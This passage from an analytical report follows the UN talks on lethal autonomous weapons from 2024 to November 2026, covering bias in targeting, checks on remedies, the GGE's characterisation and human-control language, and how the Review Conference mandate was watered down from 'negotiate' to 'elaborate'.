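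In 2024 a group of states submitted a working paper on addressing bias in autonomous weapons, and Mohan spoke on the same subject at a side event that March. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which draws on transcripts of the 2024 sessions, lists bias among the subjects on which the talks were deadlocked.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, then returned to the subject in a milder form, with a clause under which states would prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets" as much as possible. A separate clause covered automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. The draft did not mention gender or race, which probably made it easier to accept. The word "unintended" also excludes the deliberate use of facial recognition to pick out men and boys as targets, which Mohan had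 warned about in 2023.

The draft still referred to bias in the last week of talks, and on 1 September 2026 Human Rights Watch urged delegates to keep those references (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Two days later the chair circulated a revised draft, and Armenia welcomed its safeguards on bias, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) does not list bias among the things the adopted report lost, which suggests but does not confirm that the clause survived.

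The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the final report dropped all four terms. The ICRC had asked states to keep them in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law and that states interpreted them differently. The chair first tried to meet the objection by adding clarifications. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not say which of them asked for the four terms to be dropped.

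Part of the idea remains. When in den Bosch presented the report later that month, he said it required people to be able to understand the use and expected effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is closer to Wood's position than to Mohan's, since people can know what a weapon will do without knowing how it reaches its decisions.

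### Remedies, and who could check them

Mohan proposes remedies at every stage, from collecting data to choosing delegates. If these remedies became part of an agreement, states would want to know whether their rivals had carried them out. Mohan does not address this question.

| Remedy | What it might fix | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| Representative training data | Errors on groups the software has rarely seen | Very little, unless the owner shares the data |
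| Audits of data and algorithms | Higher error rates for particular groups | Published results, but not whether the weapon in service is the version tested |
| Gender training for developers, soldiers and operators | Careless labels and assumptions | Course materials, but not their effect |
| Gender-sensitive Article 36 reviews | Weapons likely to harm one group more than others | Whether a procedure exists, but usually not its findings |
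| More women among delegates | Neglect of the subject in negotiations | Nearly everything, from the lists of participants |

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Mohan takes up a proposal by Andrea Farrés Jiménez to carry out this review as usual and then break down the expected effects by gender, with gender advisers taking part. The change would be easy to make because it uses an existing procedure. In the second example, a reviewer would have to ask how often the weapon fails to detect women standing near a target, which an average error rate for all civilians would not show.

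But the existing procedure is weak. Only a few countries are known to review weapons, and their armies or defence research agencies do so with no outside check. Mohan notes that states had not managed to agree even to share good practice voluntarily. The December 2025 draft encouraged such sharing but allowed for national security and commercial secrecy.

Mohan also writes that international law requires every country to review new weapons, whether or not it has joined the Protocol. Not every government accepts this. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined, said on the last day of the September talks that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require a state to share source code or training data. On that reading, other governments could not check the data or the algorithm.

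Audits have worked in civilian life partly because outsiders could do them. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the companies' software without permission because the companies sold it to the public. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. No army will let a rival test its targeting software, and even if one did, it could change the software afterward.

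Adding women delegates is the easiest remedy to verify, but it is also the least directly connected to the weapons. Women make up about a third of the diplomats at arms control meetings such as the GGE, according to Mohan and Cho. A larger share might keep bias on the agenda, but it would not show whether any particular weapon was less biased.

In the 2022 brief, Mohan asks for independent oversight of explainable AI in the military and for standards modelled on civilian certificates for responsible AI, but does not say who would oversee it. States could perhaps agree on a common set of test images and publish their weapons' error rates by sex, age and skin colour. However, those results would also give an enemy some idea of which people the weapons tend to miss.

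## The 2025 interview on definitions, human control and a treaty by 2026

On 28 August 2025 Carnegie India published a podcast interview with Mohan about military AI. In the episode notes, Bhatt and Mohan say the Geneva talks had stalled on three subjects: how to define LAWS, how people and machines should interact, and whether rules should be voluntary or set by treaty. Mohan does not take a side in the notes. When the GGE met the following week, delegates were still debating what counts as LAWS and what human control means, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

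### LAWS as one part of military AI

A month earlier UNIDIR had published the report that Mohan wrote with Giacomo Persi Paoli, Yasmin Afina, Sarah Grand-Clement, Ioana Puscas and Jessica Abowitz. They treat LAWS as only a narrow part of their subject and point out that multilateral talks on military AI were limited to these weapons until December 2024, when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the wider subject. In the interview, Mohan separates risks in the technology itself, such as biased data, from risks in how armies use it, such as a miscalculation that escalates a conflict. A faulty early-warning system could cause that kind of miscalculation without controlling any weapon, and a treaty on LAWS would not cover it.

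Mohan also wants legal and ethical checks to cover a weapon's whole life, from design to decommissioning. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend the same for all military AI, with a new risk assessment at each stage, including software updates. Without one, an army could review a drone in January, install an update in March that lets it attack a new type of vehicle, and send it to war without having reviewed that ability.

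Mohan expects progress to depend on national AI strategies, confidence-building measures, and the involvement of people outside government. Confidence-building measures are steps that make governments less suspicious of one another, such as explaining how they test their weapons. A government can write a strategy without facing the veto in Geneva, but it can also rewrite the strategy alone. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, writes that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons relied on human judgement to check these systems, and that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The new version had not appeared by late September.

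Mohan cited Guterres's call for a binding treaty by 2026. Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly called on governments to finish negotiating by the end of that year, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Mohan did not predict in the notes whether governments would meet the deadline. The date was not absurd, since the landmine treaty took only 11 months, but that treaty's negotiators had no veto to overcome. According to Al-Monitor (2026), in den Bosch said in March 2026 that governments would realistically miss the deadline.

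### "Identify, select, and engage"

The GGE avoids the word "definition" and calls its working description of LAWS a "characterisation". In its rolling text of December 2025, the GGE described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier formula, which Sari (2026) quotes for comparison, has only "select and engage". Adding "identify" can narrow the category, because a weapon must then perform all three tasks by itself to qualify.

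Suppose officers study satellite pictures, pick out five rocket launchers in a valley and load the pictures into a drone. The drone flies to the valley, selects which launcher to attack first and destroys it without human approval. Under a "select and engage" definition, it is an autonomous weapon because it selected among the five. If the definition also requires the weapon to identify its target, the answer depends on what "identify" means. If it means working out that an object is a rocket launcher, the officers did that, and the drone falls outside the definition. The drone meets the definition if "identify" means matching what its camera sees to one of the pictures.

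The Lieber Institute's post *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats target selection as the core of the definition. By that definition, the drone would be autonomous regardless of what "identify" means.

The GGE kept all three verbs in the text it adopted in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch tried to settle cases like the drone's by reading his understanding of the paragraph into the record on the last day. On his reading, a weapon counts as LAWS if people give it only a category of targets, such as any rocket launcher in the valley, and leave it to find them. He distinguished this from a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. The drone sent after five chosen launchers therefore seems to fall outside the definition.

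But in den Bosch also said that the description depends on what a weapon can do. The same drone could presumably hunt for any launcher in the valley if told to, so on a strict reading it is an autonomous weapon even when officers send it after only five. A gun with an automatic mode that its crew never switches on would count too. This is hard to reconcile with the part of his explanation about chosen groups, and a government that wanted to keep its drones out of a treaty would naturally rely on that part.

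The emphasis on capability also addresses the old argument about the word "lethal". The adopted text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A drone built to destroy radar equipment qualifies because it can still kill the crew, and existing defensive guns seem to qualify for the same reason. The GGE did not adopt proposals to consider a weapon's purpose or main function instead. However, the text allows for later understandings, and the December draft expressly mentioned that states might exclude some types of system.

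The legal scholar Aurel Sari raises a different problem in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted text requires only that the components be "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the two phrases meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third machine fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Equipment that is not a weapon might then count as part of one and need a legal review.

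### Control that depends on the context

Under the December draft's call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea might need little supervision once somebody has switched it on, while a drone looking for vehicles in a town would need much tighter limits. The draft listed measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics;
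- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during the operation;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of these measures clearly requires a live radio link. Officers could probably satisfy them by giving the launcher drone a two-hour limit, a map of the valley, a maximum of five attacks and a self-destruct mechanism. The draft was therefore closer to the view that people can control a weapon by setting its limits in advance. It was also cautious about imposing obligations, calling human control "needed" but saying only that states "should" take the measures.

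Even so, some governments found it too strong. Türkiye insisted on the last day that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia accepts that human control helps weapons comply with humanitarian law, but told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026 that each state should choose the forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations transcript. If each state decides for itself what control requires, other states would seem to have little basis for objecting.

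Critics on the other side thought it too weak. The Turkish peace organisation PEACEMOMO and the German Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung held an event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'" during the September session, according to UNODA's programme. The ICRC (2026) wanted any treaty to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house can become a lawful target when soldiers fire from it, but a machine could identify it as one only by interpreting what is happening inside. Under the ICRC's rule, the weapon would not have to make many of the hardest judgements, but it would also lose some of its military uses.

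### The last night of the expert group

The GGE met for the last time under its mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On four of the mornings, UNIDIR, where Mohan works, ran workshops in which delegates could apply humanitarian law to realistic battlefield scenarios. Mohan had asked for more of this sort of help in her 2023 essay.

On Friday, in den Bosch suspended the public session, asked the parties to return at 19:30 and recommended that they "stop the clock", a fiction diplomats use to treat a meeting as still on its last day after midnight. The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

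Tan, summarising an investigation by the *Washington Post*, reports that the cameras were off and that civil society observers had left the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to keep up. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which covers the same investigation, the two countries forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. Mohan had blamed the deadlock partly on diplomats who lacked expertise, but here two governments used ample legal expertise to remove safeguards.

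The table compares the December draft with the adopted report, drawing on Human Rights Watch's account and on what delegations said the following week.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Prohibited | Prohibition kept |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement, exercised directly or indirectly |
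| Ethics | "Due regard" when operating the weapon | Dropped |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account here as well as in use | References dropped |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without a human | Absent |
| Reviews of modified weapons | Recommended for changes with a significant effect | Absent |

The phrase "directly or indirectly" comes from Italy's description of the report. In den Bosch had earlier asked whether indirect control is enough, and under this wording it is, which favours the governments that wanted more freedom. Human Rights Watch also complains that the report refers only to humanitarian law, whereas the draft had covered all international law. In den Bosch described the scope a little more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict".

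The cuts removed much of what Mohan had wanted from checks across a weapon's life. The report still has measures for various stages, but a rule that omits design and modified weapons would not cover the drone with the March update. France and the United States both listed reviews of modified systems among the subjects needing more work.

Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control, but both treated the report as something to build on. Human Rights Watch also had objections but thought the report was sufficient to start negotiations. That is probably right, since negotiators could have restored the missing provisions, though they would have needed the consent of the governments that had just removed them.

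### Who wants binding rules

The GGE left the question of a treaty to the Review Conference. It asked the conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next.

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and that LAWS could reduce the harm of war. It wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for several more years, more sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions, and wanted the GGE to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies. Creutz groups Israel with these two countries. Türkiye went further than the United States and said that the GGE's work should not serve even as a step towards a binding instrument.

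The United States also proposed that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure. India wanted the GGE to compare how countries were carrying out the agreed elements. Mohan had hoped for this kind of exchange in 2025. It could build trust and make a treaty easier to reach, but it also gives governments that don't want one a respectable alternative.

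Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. By early September, 76 states favoured negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. Halfway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states supporting a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Supporters differed on the details. Austria wanted a protocol and argued that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. South Africa also wanted negotiations, but warned against moving them out of the CCW. Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. Panama suggested that the GGE should meet for no more than five days if it was only going to repeat itself.

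### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a mandate on 23 October. Under it, governments would negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 and produce a draft protocol by the end of the talks, Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries from different regions had suggested finishing in 2027.

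The conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, but objections then reduced it almost word by word. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this sequence:

- By Thursday evening, the main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
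- On Friday afternoon, the text proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
- During the night, it became an ordinary protocol again, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2:00 on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
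- By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The Russian head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, also blames the United States. The Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) lists the United States, too, among the opponents of a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding.

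The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward because governments had agreed to begin drafting. The ministry had an interest in the conference's success, since a Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, had chaired it. But the claim has some basis. The new mandate is for the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate was only for "a set of elements of an instrument". Governments will also start from a characterisation they have already agreed.

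Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result an "empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. The new mandate falls short of what Switzerland itself had asked for in September, when it called negotiations the logical next step.

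The loss of "negotiate" may matter less than the time spent on it suggests, because delegates can argue over a text line by line under either verb, and Russia would have kept its veto even if the conference had adopted Schialer's proposal. Losing "protocol" was probably more serious. Governments would have begun Schialer's mandate with the aim of writing binding rules, and opponents would have had to block the result openly. Under the adopted mandate, an opponent can work on the text until the talks end and then insist that it remain voluntary.
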